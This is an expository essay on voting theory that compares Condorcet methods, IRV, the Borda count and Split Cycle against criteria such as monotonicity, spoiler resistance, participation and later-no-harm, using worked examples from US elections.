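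An exhaustive search using the pref-voting software library covered every profile with three candidates and up to 17 voters, and every profile with four candidates and up to five voters. It showed no monotonicity failures for minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method or Split Cycle, as the proofs predict. Raynaud's method fails with as few as three candidates and five voters. Stable Voting, a later method by Holliday and Pacuit that refines Split Cycle, had no failures with three candidates but fails with four candidates and four voters.

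### Hybrids with instant runoff

Other methods use IRV only to resolve cycles. The simplest elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise runs an ordinary IRV count. Green-Armytage, in *Condorcet-Hare Hybrid Methods*, recommends four close relatives for elections in which voters have reason to vote strategically:

- **Benham** eliminates the candidate with the fewest first preferences until one of the remaining candidates beats all the others.
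- **Smith-AV** removes everyone outside the Smith set and then runs an IRV count.
- **Tideman** alternates between these two operations, returning to the Smith set after each elimination.
- **Woodall** runs an IRV count on all the candidates and elects the member of the Smith set who lasts longest.

Green-Armytage expects the four Condorcet-IRV hybrids to agree in the vast majority of elections. In a three-way cycle they all give the same result as IRV, so they can fail monotonicity as IRV does.

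In the 2021 Minneapolis race, for example, the margins in *BallotRank* show that Worlobah beat Arab by 15 votes, Arab beat Gordon by 225, and Gordon beat Worlobah by 73. The hybrids elect Worlobah, as IRV did. They also share IRV's monotonicity failure, electing Gordon instead if 456 voters move Worlobah above Arab. Those swaps raise Worlobah's margin over Arab to 927 and leave the other two margins unchanged, so the cycle remains and the hybrids still use first preferences.

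Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle respond in the opposite way. Before the swaps, they elect Arab, whose 15-vote loss is the smallest. After the swaps, Arab's loss is the largest and Worlobah's 73-vote loss is the smallest, so Worlobah wins.

Monotonicity failures in Condorcet methods should be rare in public elections, because they can occur only when there is a cycle. IRV can also fail monotonicity when there is a Condorcet winner, as it did in Alaska and Burlington, where no Condorcet method could have failed.

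### Monotone methods that are not Condorcet consistent

Some monotone methods are not Condorcet consistent. Plurality and the Borda count are monotone because moving a candidate up a ballot never reduces that candidate's first preferences or points, and never increases a rival's. But plurality elects R in the 100-voter profile, where C is the Condorcet winner, and the Borda count does not elect the Condorcet winner in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's 21-voter example.

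| | Monotone | Not monotone |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet consistent | Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze, Split Cycle, Black | Baldwin, Raynaud, Stable Voting, the IRV hybrids |
| Not Condorcet consistent | Plurality, Borda count | IRV, top-two runoff |

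## Weaker forms of independence that can be satisfied

A method that follows the majority between two candidates must have spoilers in some elections with a cycle, so no such method meets removal independence on every profile. Arrow's theorem shows that no acceptable ranking rule can satisfy his version of independence. We can still keep part of these guarantees, either by considering only electorates whose rankings cannot produce a cycle or by weakening the conditions so that a method has to prevent only some kinds of interference by third candidates.

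### Ballots that cannot produce a cycle

Suppose that every voter ranks all the candidates, and that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Any two majorities of the same electorate share at least one voter, so some voter belongs to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. That voter ranks the three candidates A, B, C. By the same reasoning, at least one voter ranks them B, C, A and at least one ranks them C, A, B. The cycle therefore cannot occur unless each of these three rankings is used by at least one voter.

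Single-peaked preferences exclude one of the three rankings needed for a majority cycle among three candidates. Each candidate comes last in one of those rankings, but when the candidates are arranged along a line, nobody ranks the middle one last. Longer cycles always contain a cycle of three if no contest is tied, so with an odd number of voters the majority preferences form a transitive ranking. Pairwise majority rule then meets all of Arrow's conditions except unrestricted ballots. There is always a Condorcet winner, and removing a candidate leaves the others on the same line, so Condorcet methods have no spoilers.

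Other methods can still have spoilers on such ballots. The 100-voter profile is single-peaked, yet R is a spoiler under IRV and C is a spoiler under plurality. The Borda count can have a spoiler with only five voters. Suppose three rank the candidates A, C, B and two rank them C, B, A, which is single-peaked with C in the middle. C wins with 7 points to A's 6 and B's 2. Without B, A beats C by 3 votes to 2.

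The economists Dasgupta and Maskin (2008), in *On the Robustness of Majority Rule*, show that this advantage of majority rule is general. They list five conditions:

- respecting unanimous preferences;
- treating voters alike;
- treating candidates alike;
- independence of irrelevant alternatives, by which they mean removal independence;
- producing a clear winner except in rare ties.

They then ask which restrictions on voters' rankings allow a method to meet all five. Majority rule meets all five under every restriction that allows any other method to do so, and essentially every other method fails under some restriction where majority rule succeeds. Removal independence partly explains this, because it conflicts with majority rule between two candidates exactly where cycles can arise.

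*Strategy-Proofness, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) extends the result to tactical voting by adding the requirement that no group of voters can gain by misreporting its preferences. Whenever the rankings voters may hold allow some method to meet all the requirements, majority rule is the only method that does. When preferences are single-peaked, for example, majority rule elects the middle voter's favourite. A voter on the left can't gain by misreporting, because they can shift the middle only by pretending to be on the right, which moves the winner further from their own favourite.

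Real ballots do not obey such restrictions exactly. In Alaska's August 2022 election, with Begich as the middle candidate, 8,297 voters, about 4 percent of the total, ranked him last, behind Palin and Peltola. All six possible rankings of the three candidates appeared, so the theorem did not rule out a cycle, but none occurred. A few stray ballots cannot create a cycle, which needs large blocs of voters behind the three rankings that produce it.

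### Clones

Tideman proposed independence of clones in 1987. Two or more candidates are clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them. Under this criterion, removing one clone must not change which outsiders win, and if a clone won before the removal, one of the remaining clones must win after it.

Holliday and Pacuit illustrate this with the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which George W. Bush had 2,912,790 votes, Al Gore 2,912,253 and Ralph Nader 97,488. Suppose that all of Gore's voters ranked Nader second, and all of Nader's and Bush's voters ranked Gore second. Gore and Nader are then clones. Plurality elects Bush by 537 votes, but without Nader, Gore would win by 96,951.

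Clones hurt each other under plurality but can help each other under the Borda count. In the five-voter example, B is a clone of C, and C wins only because B is running. A party could therefore gain under the Borda count by nominating a second, weaker candidate.

IRV has neither problem. When it eliminates a clone, all of that candidate's ballots transfer to another clone if one remains. An extra clone adds a round to the count, but the candidates who aren't clones keep the same totals and are eliminated in the same order.

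Minimax is not independent of clones. Removing the last two voters from the 69-voter profile in which it elected a Condorcet loser makes A, B and C clones, since 35 voters rank all three above D and 32 rank all three below. If only one of them ran against D, it would win 35 to 32. When all three run, they form a cycle with margins of 21, 23 and 23, while D's worst loss is by 3, so minimax elects D. Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle elect B.

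Exact clones are rare in real elections. Some Florida voters, for example, would surely have ranked Bush between Gore and Nader. Independence of clones also permits some spoilers. In the 100-voter profile, L and C are clones because they are next to each other on every ballot. Either would beat R in a two-way race, so the condition requires one of them to win, and IRV elects L. But the condition still allows the presence of R, who is not a clone, to determine which of the two wins.

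### Candidates outside the Smith set, and local independence

A different condition requires that the winner stay the same when a candidate outside the Smith set is removed. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat everyone outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, that candidate is the only member of the Smith set, so no loser can be a spoiler. Otherwise, only members of the Smith set can be spoilers.

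Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle meet this condition. So does Smith-AV, which deletes the outsiders before running an IRV count. Plurality, IRV and the Borda count fail it, and so does minimax, which can elect an outsider.

H. Peyton Young's local independence applies to methods that rank all the candidates. It requires that removing the first-place or last-place candidate leave the others in the same order. If a court disqualifies the winner, for example, the runner-up should win a recount.

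IRV meets the part of this condition about removing the last-placed candidate, because it eliminates that candidate first and removing them only skips a round. But removing the winner can change the order of the others. In the 100-voter profile, the order of finish is L, R, C, but if L drops out, C beats R by 63 to 37.

Kemeny's rule, which chooses the ranking that agrees with as many of the voters' pairwise preferences as possible, is locally independent. If the other candidates could be put in a better order after the last-placed candidate was removed, adding that candidate back at the bottom would give a better ranking of the whole field, so the original ranking could not have been the best. The same argument applies to removing the first-placed candidate.

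Ranked pairs also meets the condition. This follows from a result of Zavist and Tideman, which Holliday and Pacuit cite. If X finishes above Y, a chain of pairwise wins leads down the ranking from X to Y, and if Y beats X head-to-head, each win in the chain is at least as large as Y's. The chain's other candidates all rank between X and Y, so removing any other candidate from the top or bottom of the ranking leaves the chain intact.

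Schulze's method fails local independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the four-candidate example where it disagrees with ranked pairs, it ranks the candidates B, D, A, C. Removing C leaves a cycle in which D beats A by 11, A beats B by 3 and B beats D by 1. D's loss is the smallest, so D wins instead of B.

Even a locally independent method can have a spoiler in the middle of the ranking. In Oakland's 2022 school board race, ranked pairs puts Hutchinson first, Resnick second and Manigo third. Without Resnick, Manigo would beat Hutchinson by 46 votes.

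### Immunity to spoilers

Holliday and Pacuit designed immunity to spoilers for cases like R's in the 100-voter profile. It requires that if X would win without Z in the race and X beats Z head to head, X must still win when Z runs and loses. IRV breaks this rule because C would win without R and beats R by 63 to 37, yet L wins when R runs.

In a three-way race without ties, this condition is equivalent to Condorcet consistency for any method that follows the majority between two candidates, because a candidate who would beat the other rival if Z left, and who also beats Z, is the Condorcet winner. IRV therefore violates immunity in such a race exactly when it eliminates a Condorcet winner. Arab's effect on the 2021 Minneapolis race is not a violation, because Gordon, who would have won without Arab, lost to Arab head-to-head.

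A weaker condition requires that if X would win without Z and beats Z head-to-head, adding Z cannot make a third candidate win instead of X. A Condorcet method can violate this condition only when there are at least four candidates and no Condorcet winner. Minimax always satisfies it, because it elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head loss is smallest. If X beats Z, adding Z leaves X's worst loss unchanged and cannot reduce anyone else's, so only Z can replace X as the winner.

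Ranked pairs and Schulze's method can fail. These margins, which follow the pattern of Holliday and Pacuit's example, show how this happens with ranked pairs:

| Win | Margin | Win | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| C over E | 20 | D over A | 10 |
| E over B | 18 | E over D | 8 |
| A over B | 16 | A over E | 6 |
| B over C | 14 | D over B | 4 |
| C over D | 12 | C over A | 2 |

Without E, ranked pairs locks in A over B, B over C and C over D, and A wins. When E runs, the method first locks in C over E and E over B, so it skips B over C. It then locks in C over D and D over A, and C wins. A loses because E runs, even though A beats E. Split Cycle leaves both A and C undefeated, so A can still win, but the election needs a tie-breaker.

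Immunity does not apply when the newcomer wins. In the 67-voter example, minimax would elect B if D did not run, and B beats D, but minimax elects D when D runs. Split Cycle also meets a stronger condition, stability for winners, which requires B to keep winning.

Holliday and Pacuit simulated elections with seven candidates. In more than half of the cases where Schulze's method named fewer winners than Split Cycle, a newcomer had displaced a candidate who beat that newcomer head to head. On 315 sets of real ballots, however, the two methods always chose the same winners.

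| Method | Clones | Outside the Smith set | Local independence | Immunity to spoilers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | no | no | no |
| IRV | yes | no | no | no |
| Borda count | no | no | no | no |
| Minimax | no | no | no | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes, ties aside | yes | yes | no |
| Schulze | yes | yes | no | no |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | – | yes |

Local independence does not apply to Split Cycle because it does not produce a full ranking.

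### Coherent IIA and the case for Split Cycle

Coherent IIA is a weaker version of Arrow's independence. Holliday and Pacuit apply it to rules that determine which candidates defeat which, with the undefeated candidates as winners. If X defeats Y on one profile, X must also defeat Y on a second profile that meets two conditions. Each voter must rank X and Y the same way on both profiles, and it must be possible to get the second profile's margins from the first's only by removing candidates other than X and Y, or by shrinking or erasing margins in contests other than X against Y. The second condition ensures that cycles are no stronger on the second profile than on the first.

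A new cycle can therefore cancel a defeat, but changes that only weaken cycles cannot. Voters also cannot reverse a defeat by moving other candidates in their rankings. If they could make X defeat Y on one profile and Y defeat X on another, both defeats would survive when all other candidates drop out. The two-way race would then be the same in both cases, so X and Y would have to defeat each other, which is impossible. IRV fails even this requirement, since moving R on the 100-voter profile can reverse the order of L and C.

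Holliday and Pacuit combine Coherent IIA with five more familiar conditions:

- The rule treats voters alike and candidates alike.
- At least one candidate is always undefeated.
- Duplicating every ballot cancels no defeats.
- In a two-way race, a candidate who defeats the other still does so after gaining support.
- Adding two ballots with exactly opposite rankings changes no defeats.

They prove that any rule meeting all six conditions recognises only defeats that Split Cycle also recognises. Oakland's cycle shows the main idea. Suppose a rule counted Manigo's 46-vote win over Hutchinson as a defeat. If the other two margins, 299 and 557, shrank to 46, Manigo would still defeat Hutchinson by Coherent IIA. But the three wins would then be the same size, so a rule that treats everyone alike would have to count them all as defeats, and every candidate would be defeated. The same argument applies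 to the smallest win in any cycle, which is the win Split Cycle discards.

Split Cycle is not the only rule that meets the six conditions, because a rule under which no candidate ever defeats another also meets them. In *An Axiomatic Characterization of Split Cycle*, Ding, Holliday and Pacuit (2022) add two conditions and show that Split Cycle is the only rule that meets all eight. The first is that a majority win that belongs to no cycle must count as a defeat. The second is that if Y does not defeat X, adding a voter who prefers X to Y must not make Y defeat X.

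Split Cycle handles every possible profile, respects unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It satisfies neither full independence nor Arrow's requirement of a transitive ranking. Its defeats never form a cycle, but they need not be transitive. In the four-candidate example where Schulze's method and ranked pairs disagree, D defeats A and A defeats C, but D does not defeat C, because a majority prefers C to D.

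Holliday and Pacuit use two older theorems to show why giving up only one of these is not enough:

- Baigent proved in 1987 that if a rule with at least four candidates keeps the transitive ranking and respects unanimous preferences, merely banning reversals gives some voter a veto. No candidate can finish above another whom that voter prefers. Only one voter can have this power, so the rule cannot treat voters alike.
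- Blau and Deb proved in 1977 that keeping Arrow's full independence while requiring only that defeats never form a cycle also creates vetoes, if the rule is monotone and treats candidates alike. With five candidates and an electorate divided into five equal groups, at least one group can block any defeat its members all oppose. If the rule treats voters alike, every fifth of the electorate has this power.

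The argument for Split Cycle is only as strong as the argument for Coherent IIA, which assumes that the margins in a cycle should determine when to set a majority aside. Someone who thinks third candidates should matter in another way has no reason to accept Coherent IIA.

### Maskin's modified independence

Maskin's *A Resolution of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* weakens Arrow's condition differently, by letting the collective order of X and Y also depend on which candidates each voter ranks between them. Maskin argues that Arrow's condition is stricter than necessary to rule out spoilers, and that it prevents a method from responding to how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another.

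The Borda count meets this condition, because a ballot that ranks X above Y adds one point to X's lead over Y, plus one for each candidate ranked between them. Maskin proves that the Borda count is the only method that meets the modified condition together with Arrow's other conditions, May's conditions for majority rule and a mild consistency requirement.

The modified condition does rule out some vote-splitting. Suppose five of R's supporters in the 100-voter profile move R from first place to last, so that they rank C, L, R. No voter ranks R between C and L before or after the change, so the order of C and L should stay the same. Under IRV, R is now eliminated first and C beats L, so IRV fails the condition.

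But a third candidate can still change the result by moving between two others. Suppose that three voters rank A, C, B and two rank C, A, B. A wins the Borda count with 8 points to C's 7. If the last two voters move B above A, the ballots become those of the earlier five-voter example, and C wins 7 to 6. Holliday and Pacuit use that example to show that the Borda count fails both independence of clones and immunity to spoilers. Split Cycle satisfies both but fails modified independence. Modified independence is therefore a better argument for counting strength of preference than a protection against spoilers.

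### Whether ranked-choice voting "solves the spoiler problem"

In *Plurality wins in the 2026 midterms*, published by FairVote on 1 December, Buskey, Otis and Hutchinson (2026) write that ranked-choice voting "ensures majority rule and solves the spoiler problem". They reason that if a voter's first choice has no chance of winning, the ballot counts for the next choice.

This is right about minor candidates. The first candidate that IRV eliminates cannot be a spoiler, because the count continues as if that candidate had never run. The same is true of a group of candidates who together have fewer first preferences than any other candidate. In Mississippi's Senate race, the Democrat led the Republican by 8,031 votes, and an independent, Ty Pinkins, had 20,469. Under IRV, Pinkins could not have changed which of the other two won.

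Removing a possible spoiler does not always change the winner. In Montana's Senate race, the Republican Kurt Alme led the independent Seth Bodnar by 50,998 votes, and the Democrat Alani Bankhead received 59,950. Even if all of Bankhead's voters had chosen between the other two, Bodnar would have needed more than 92 percent of them to win.

IRV does not "solve" the spoiler problem in general. In a three-way IRV race, a spoiler is always the runner-up, because removing the candidate eliminated first does not change the winner. The runner-up has more first preferences than the eliminated candidate, and the two together have more than half, so a spoiler needs more than a quarter of the vote. The spoiler R leads the 100-voter profile with 37 percent. Counting only the last three candidates, Palin had 31 percent in Alaska and Wright had 37 percent in Burlington.

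Buskey and colleagues also promise that "more candidates can run". If reform makes third candidates strong enough to reach the final round, IRV's protection against spoilers no longer covers them. Such spoilers have been rare so far, with three in the 182 American races that Graham-Squire and McCune checked. FairVote could accurately say that IRV stops minor candidates from spoiling elections and seldom lets major ones do so.

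## What Condorcet methods must give up

Under IRV, extra voters who rank the winner first can never make that candidate lose. Some Condorcet methods lack this guarantee. Suppose a Condorcet method elects X, although Y beats X by 9 votes and Y's worst loss is by 3. Four more people then vote, all ranking X first and Y second. Y's lead over X shrinks to 5, but Y gains four votes against every other candidate, which turns the loss by 3 into a win by 1. Y now beats every rival, so the method must elect Y instead of X.

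A Condorcet method that meets positive involvement therefore can't elect X on the original ballots. More generally, it can't elect anyone who loses to some Y by more than Y's own worst loss. Holliday (2024), in *An impossibility theorem concerning positive involvement in voting*, calls the remaining candidates the defensible set. With complete ballots, unequal margins always differ by at least two, so the number of new voters can fall between them.

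Black's method, which elects the Borda winner when there is a cycle, fails the test on the ballots from Oakland's 2022 school board race. It would elect Resnick, who lost to Hutchinson by 299 votes. Hutchinson's only head-to-head loss was to Manigo, by 46 votes. If 47 more people had voted, ranking Resnick first and Hutchinson second, Hutchinson would have beaten Manigo by one vote and Resnick by 252, so Black's method would have elected Hutchinson instead of Resnick.

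Minimax satisfies positive involvement, which means that adding a ballot that ranks a winner X first cannot make X lose. The ballot improves all of X's margins by one and any rival's worst margin by at most one, so X still wins. Split Cycle satisfies positive involvement for a similar reason. For any rival Y, the added ballot cuts Y's margin over X by one and weakens the strongest path from X back to Y by at most one, so an undefeated X stays undefeated.

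Ranked pairs can fail, as these margins show:

| Win | Before | After two more B, D, A, C ballots |
|---|---|---|
| D over A | 15 | 17 |
| C over D | 13 | 11 |
| A over C | 11 | 13 |
| B over C | 7 | 9 |
| A over B | 5 | 3 |
| D over B | 3 | 1 |

Before the change, ranked pairs locks in D over A and C over D, so it skips A over C. It then locks in B over C, which completes a chain from B through C and D to A. The method therefore skips A's and D's wins over B, and B is elected. After the change, A over C comes before C over D, so the method locks in A over C and skips C over D. No chain now leads from B to A or D, so the method locks in both wins over B and elects D, which means that two extra first preferences for B have made B lose. Minimax still elects B, and Split Cycle leaves both B and D undefeated. Schulze's method passes here but fails on other ballots.

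The guarantees for minimax and Split Cycle apply to ballots with a single first choice. Duddy (2014), in *Condorcet's principle and the strong no-show paradoxes*, proves that if voters may rank candidates equal, every Condorcet method violates both positive and negative involvement when there are at least four candidates. That result must depend on ties, since the argument for minimax holds for any ballot that ranks one candidate alone at the top.

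### Moulin's theorem

Positive involvement protects only a voter's first choice. Participation is stronger, because it requires that voters never get a worse result by voting than by staying home, however they rank the candidates. Moulin (1988) proved in *Condorcet's principle implies the no show paradox* that no Condorcet method that always names one winner can satisfy participation when there are at least four candidates and 25 voters.

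Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, reduced the number of voters to 12. They used a SAT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. A version of their proof starts with these ten ballots:

| Voters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A | B | D | C |
| 3 | B | D | C | A |
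| 3 | C | A | B | D |
| 2 | D | C | A | B |

Swapping A with D and B with C leaves this table unchanged, so we can assume that the method elects A or B. The same argument with the letters swapped covers C and D.

Now two more voters join, both ranking the candidates in the order A, B, C, D. By participation, the winner must still be A or B, because otherwise the new voters would have got a better result by not voting. There are now 12 voters, and there are two cases to consider.

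**A wins with 12 voters.** If two of the B, D, C, A voters leave, A must still win. They rank A last, so any other winner would mean that voting had hurt them. If one voter who ranks the candidates A, C, D, B then joins, A must win again, but C now beats each rival by 6 votes to 5.

**B wins with 12 voters.** Remove one of the two D, C, A, B voters. They rank B last, so B must still win. Then remove two of the C, A, B, D voters. They would prefer A or C to B, so the winner must now be B or D. Nine voters remain:

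- If B wins, add two voters who rank the candidates B, A, D, C. B must still win, but A now beats B and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.
- If D wins, remove one A, B, C, D voter, who ranks D last, and add three voters who rank the candidates D, C, B, A. D must still win, but B now beats A and C by 6 to 5 and D by 7 to 4.

Each case ends with a Condorcet winner whom the method is not allowed to elect. For more than four candidates, we can put the extra ones at the bottom of every ballot, where they can't win. With only one voter, that voter's favourite is the Condorcet winner and so is elected. If adding a later voter then made a bottom candidate win, that voter would have done better by not voting.

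With four candidates, the theorem needs at least 12 voters. For up to 11, the solver produced a Condorcet method that meets participation, as a table listing a winner for each of 1,204,215 possible sets of margins. The method chooses a minimax winner in 99.8 percent of them and always chooses from the Smith set. In principle, a committee of 11 with four options could use it, but nobody could explain its choices except by pointing to the table. Brandt, Geist and Peters could not check whether the theorem holds for fewer than 12 voters with five candidates, because there are too many possible rankings.

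Familiar methods violate participation with fewer voters. Seven are enough for any method that always picks a minimax winner, and four for any that always picks a winner under Kemeny's rule. If a method may declare ties, the theorem still holds, but from 17 voters if they judge a tie by the best candidate in it and from 14 if they judge it by the worst.

These failures can occur only when at least one of the two electorates, with or without the voters in question, has no Condorcet winner. Suppose a group of like-minded voters joins and the Condorcet winner changes from X to Y. Y has gained on X, so the new voters must prefer Y to X, and voting has helped them. Cycles are rare in American public elections, so participation failures are a smaller practical problem for Condorcet methods there than the theorem might suggest.

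### Four criteria that no method can combine

Since minimax and Split Cycle meet positive involvement, a Condorcet method can keep this part of participation, but at a cost. Holliday (2026), in *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement*, proves that no method for five or more candidates can meet all four of these criteria:

| Method | Elects a Condorcet winner | Never elects a Condorcet loser | Positive involvement | Resolvability |
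|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda count | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Minimax | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Split Cycle | yes | yes | yes | no |

Resolvability requires that adding one ballot can make any tied candidate the sole winner, so that ties happen only by coincidence. Minimax meets it only if the extra voter may rank some candidates equal. If ballots can't rank candidates equal, a variant of minimax that breaks ties by comparing the candidates' second-worst contests meets it.

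The proof starts with 219 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 69 | D, A, C, E, B |
| 64 | E, B, A, C, D |
| 46 | B, C, A, E, D |
| 20 | C, D, E, B, A |
| 18 | D, B, A, C, E |
| 2 | E, D, C, B, A |

Only A and D are defensible, and D is the Condorcet loser, so A must win. The ballots then change in four steps:

1. Add 26 voters who rank the candidates A, D, B, E, C. By positive involvement, A is still among the winners. If A is tied, one more ballot can make A the sole winner.
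2. Remove seven D, A, C, E, B voters. D can't win now, because D would then still be among the winners when these seven returned, and A was the only winner with them present. The only other defensible candidate is B, so B wins.
3. Add 23 voters who rank the candidates B, D, E, A, C. B is still among the winners, and at most one more ballot makes B the sole winner.
4. Remove seven D, B, A, C, E voters. D can't win, for the same reason as in step 2. But D is now the only defensible candidate, so nobody can win.

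The margins in the second and fourth steps are far enough apart that the one or two extra ballots make no difference.

Each method in the table avoids the contradiction at a different point. Minimax elects D at the start, because D's worst loss is by 41 and A's is by 81. The Borda count elects A after step 2, when B beats A by 62 and has no loss larger than 58. If 59 more voters ranked A first and B second, B would be the Condorcet winner, but A would still win the Borda count. Split Cycle leaves B and D undefeated after step 3, and no single ballot can change that. Ranked pairs elects D after step 4 but elects B if the seven voters who rank D first return.

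The theorem still holds under a looser version of resolvability, such as one that lets a method use up to ten ballots to break a tie. Replacing every voter in the proof with ten identical ones multiplies all the margins by ten, and the same argument works. Holliday also proves the theorem with independence of clones in place of the Condorcet loser criterion, and with negative involvement in place of positive involvement.

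### Three and four candidates

The conflict disappears with three candidates. Minimax then meets all four of Holliday's criteria, and Moulin showed that it also meets participation if a fixed order of candidates settles any ties.

In *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, Brandt, Dong and Peters (2024) consider Condorcet methods whose result doesn't change when every ballot is doubled. They prove that any such method that meets participation with three candidates can elect only minimax winners.

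Suppose that A beats B by 11, B beats C by 9 and C beats A by 1. Minimax elects A. Positive involvement rules out B, because B's loss to A by 11 is larger than A's worst loss, which is by 1. It doesn't rule out C, because C's loss to B by 9 is smaller than B's loss to A. But suppose C wins and two more people vote B, C, A. A now beats B by 9, B beats C by 11 and C beats A by 3. C's loss to B is now larger than B's worst loss, and B's loss to A is still larger than A's worst loss. A must therefore win, so by voting, the two new voters have replaced their second choice with their last.

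Ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle all choose the same winner as minimax in a three-way cycle with unequal margins, so they also satisfy participation there. Black's method and the hybrids with IRV sometimes choose a different winner, as they would have in Oakland and Minneapolis, so they must violate participation for some sets of ballots. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) also singles out minimax for three candidates, using positive involvement, immunity to spoilers and May's conditions for majority rule.

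Minimax is harder to justify when voters can leave candidates unranked. Woodall (1996), in *Monotonicity and Single-Seat Election Rules*, considers 30 voters, of whom 11 rank A first and B second, 7 rank only B and 12 rank only C. A beats B by 4, B beats C by 6 and C beats A by 1. A Condorcet method with positive involvement can't elect B, because adding two ballots that rank B first and A second would make A the Condorcet winner. It can't elect C either, because adding five ballots that rank C first and B second would make B the Condorcet winner. It therefore has to elect A, although only 11 voters rank A at all and 12 rank C first.

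Woodall thinks that how bad this is depends on what a short ballot means. If C's supporters don't mind whether A or B wins, electing A is not a serious error. If they listed only C because they reject both A and B, C has more support than A.

Whether any voting method can meet all four criteria with four candidates remains an open question. Holliday showed in 2024 that no method can if its winners depend only on the order of the margins by size, as they do in minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze's method and Split Cycle. A four-candidate method that met all four criteria would have to use the actual sizes of the margins, for example by adding them up, as the Borda count does. Whether such a method exists would matter for Alaska, whose general elections have four finalists.

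### Combining two electorates

Condorcet methods also fail reinforcement, as H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978: a candidate can win two separate groups and lose the whole. Brandt, Dong and Peters give a short version with nine voters, which they credit to Keyvan Kardel:

| Group | Ballots |
|---|---|
| Six voters | 2 A, B, C; 2 B, C, A; 2 C, A, B |
| Three voters | 2 A, C, B; 1 C, A, B |

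Six of the nine voters form a balanced cycle among three candidates. Let A be the candidate a Condorcet method elects from this group. Among the other three voters, A beats both rivals, so the method must elect A there too. Among all nine voters, however, C beats both A and B by 5 to 4, so C is the Condorcet winner and A loses despite winning in both groups.

Under the Borda count or any other positional scoring rule, the six voters would not change the result, because they give each candidate two first places, two second places and two third places, and so the same number of points. In head-to-head contests, however, they favour C over A by 4 to 2, which overturns A's one-vote lead among the other three voters.

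Moulin asked in a 2022 lecture for the smallest number of voters for which the theorem holds. Brandt, Dong and Peters found by computer that the number is eight. They also built a variant of minimax that satisfies reinforcement with up to seven voters, though it doesn't treat all candidates equally.

As with participation, the failure can occur only if at least one group has no Condorcet winner. If A beats every rival in both groups, A also beats every rival in the whole electorate, because the margins add. IRV lacks even this guarantee. In the 100-voter profile, C beats both rivals in each of the two districts but loses the combined IRV election.

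Kemeny's rule satisfies a weaker version of reinforcement that applies to whole rankings. If the same ranking is best for two groups, it is also best for the combined electorate, because a ranking's agreements with voters' pairwise preferences add up across groups. The nine-voter example doesn't contradict this, because its two groups have no best ranking in common. The best ranking for the three voters is A, C, B, while three rankings tie for the six voters: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B.

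### When a second choice hurts the first

IRV meets later-no-harm because it doesn't count a voter's second choice until it has eliminated the first. No Condorcet method meets it. In an example based on Woodall's proof, 15 people vote. Three rank only A, three rank only B and three rank only C. Two rank A, C, B; two rank B, A, C; and two rank C, B, A. Suppose a Condorcet method elects A. If the three voters who ranked only A add B as their second choice, B beats A 7–5 and C 8–7, so the method must elect B instead. The ballots are symmetric, so the same problem arises if the method first elects B or C.

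B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each by 7 votes to 5. The ballots are symmetric among the three candidates, so we can again call the winner A. Suppose the three voters who ranked only A add B as a second choice and C as a third. B now beats C by 8 to 7 and still beats A by 7 to 5, so B is the Condorcet winner, and A loses because these voters named a second choice. If the method had broken the original tie by lot, they would have reduced A's chance of winning from one in three to zero.

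A single voter can make their first choice lose by changing a later choice instead of adding one. Hugh Warren, a council member of Britain's Electoral Reform Society, gives an example with 99 voters and three candidates in a cycle, where each candidate beats one rival by 50 to 49. Whichever candidate wins, one of that candidate's supporters can make the candidate lose by swapping the second and third choices on their ballot.

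Listing more candidates below A doesn't change A's head-to-head contests, because a voter who ranks A and omits B already counts as preferring A to B. A voter's later choices can therefore hurt A only if A was winning without being the Condorcet winner.

But voters can create a cycle by leaving candidates off their ballots. In Alaska's August 2022 election, 47,407 of Peltola's supporters ranked Begich second. A Condorcet method would have counted those choices and elected Begich. If at least 37,600 of these voters had ranked only Peltola, Palin would have beaten Begich, producing a cycle, and the hybrids with IRV would have eliminated Begich and elected Peltola. Under these hybrids, Peltola would therefore have lost because her supporters ranked Begich second.

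Under minimax, Peltola's supporters could not have helped her by withholding their second choices. She lost to Begich head-to-head by 8,408 votes, while Palin lost to her by only 5,240, so she could not have won a cycle among the three. If at least 42,840 of her supporters who ranked Begich second had left him off their ballots, minimax would have elected Palin.

Woodall's *Properties of Preferential Election Rules* (1994) reports that supporters of the single transferable vote usually consider later-no-harm very important, whereas the philosopher Michael Dummett called it "quite unreasonable". IRV provides this guarantee by ignoring the preferences that make a squeezed candidate the Condorcet winner. Peltola's supporters could safely rank Begich second under IRV because the count would never use that choice while she was in the race.

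Later-no-harm can also conflict with monotonicity. Woodall proves that no reasonable method can be monotone if it meets later-no-harm, never lets later choices help a candidate the voter ranked earlier, and always elects someone from any set of candidates that a majority ranks above all others.

He calls a method reasonable if it treats voters alike and candidates alike, depends only on the proportions of each type of ballot, and rarely produces ties. IRV meets the condition on majorities and the two conditions on later choices, so it could become monotone only by giving up at least one of the three. Plurality is monotone and meets both conditions on later choices because it ignores those choices, but it fails the condition on majorities.

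Woodall's proposal, Descending Acquiescing Coalitions, gives up later-no-harm and Condorcet consistency but is monotone and satisfies participation. It ranks every set of candidates by the number of voters who don't prefer anyone outside the set to anyone in it. Starting with the set that has the most such voters, it eliminates everyone outside each set in turn, skipping any set that contains none of the remaining candidates.

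In one of Woodall's examples, 25 voters rank four candidates: six vote ACBD, three ADBC, three ADCB, four BCAD, four CABD and five DBCA. Fourteen voters rank A, B and C above D, which eliminates D. The next largest group is the 12 voters who rank A first, so B and C are eliminated and A is elected. But C is the Condorcet winner, beating A and B by 13 to 12 each and D by 14 to 11.

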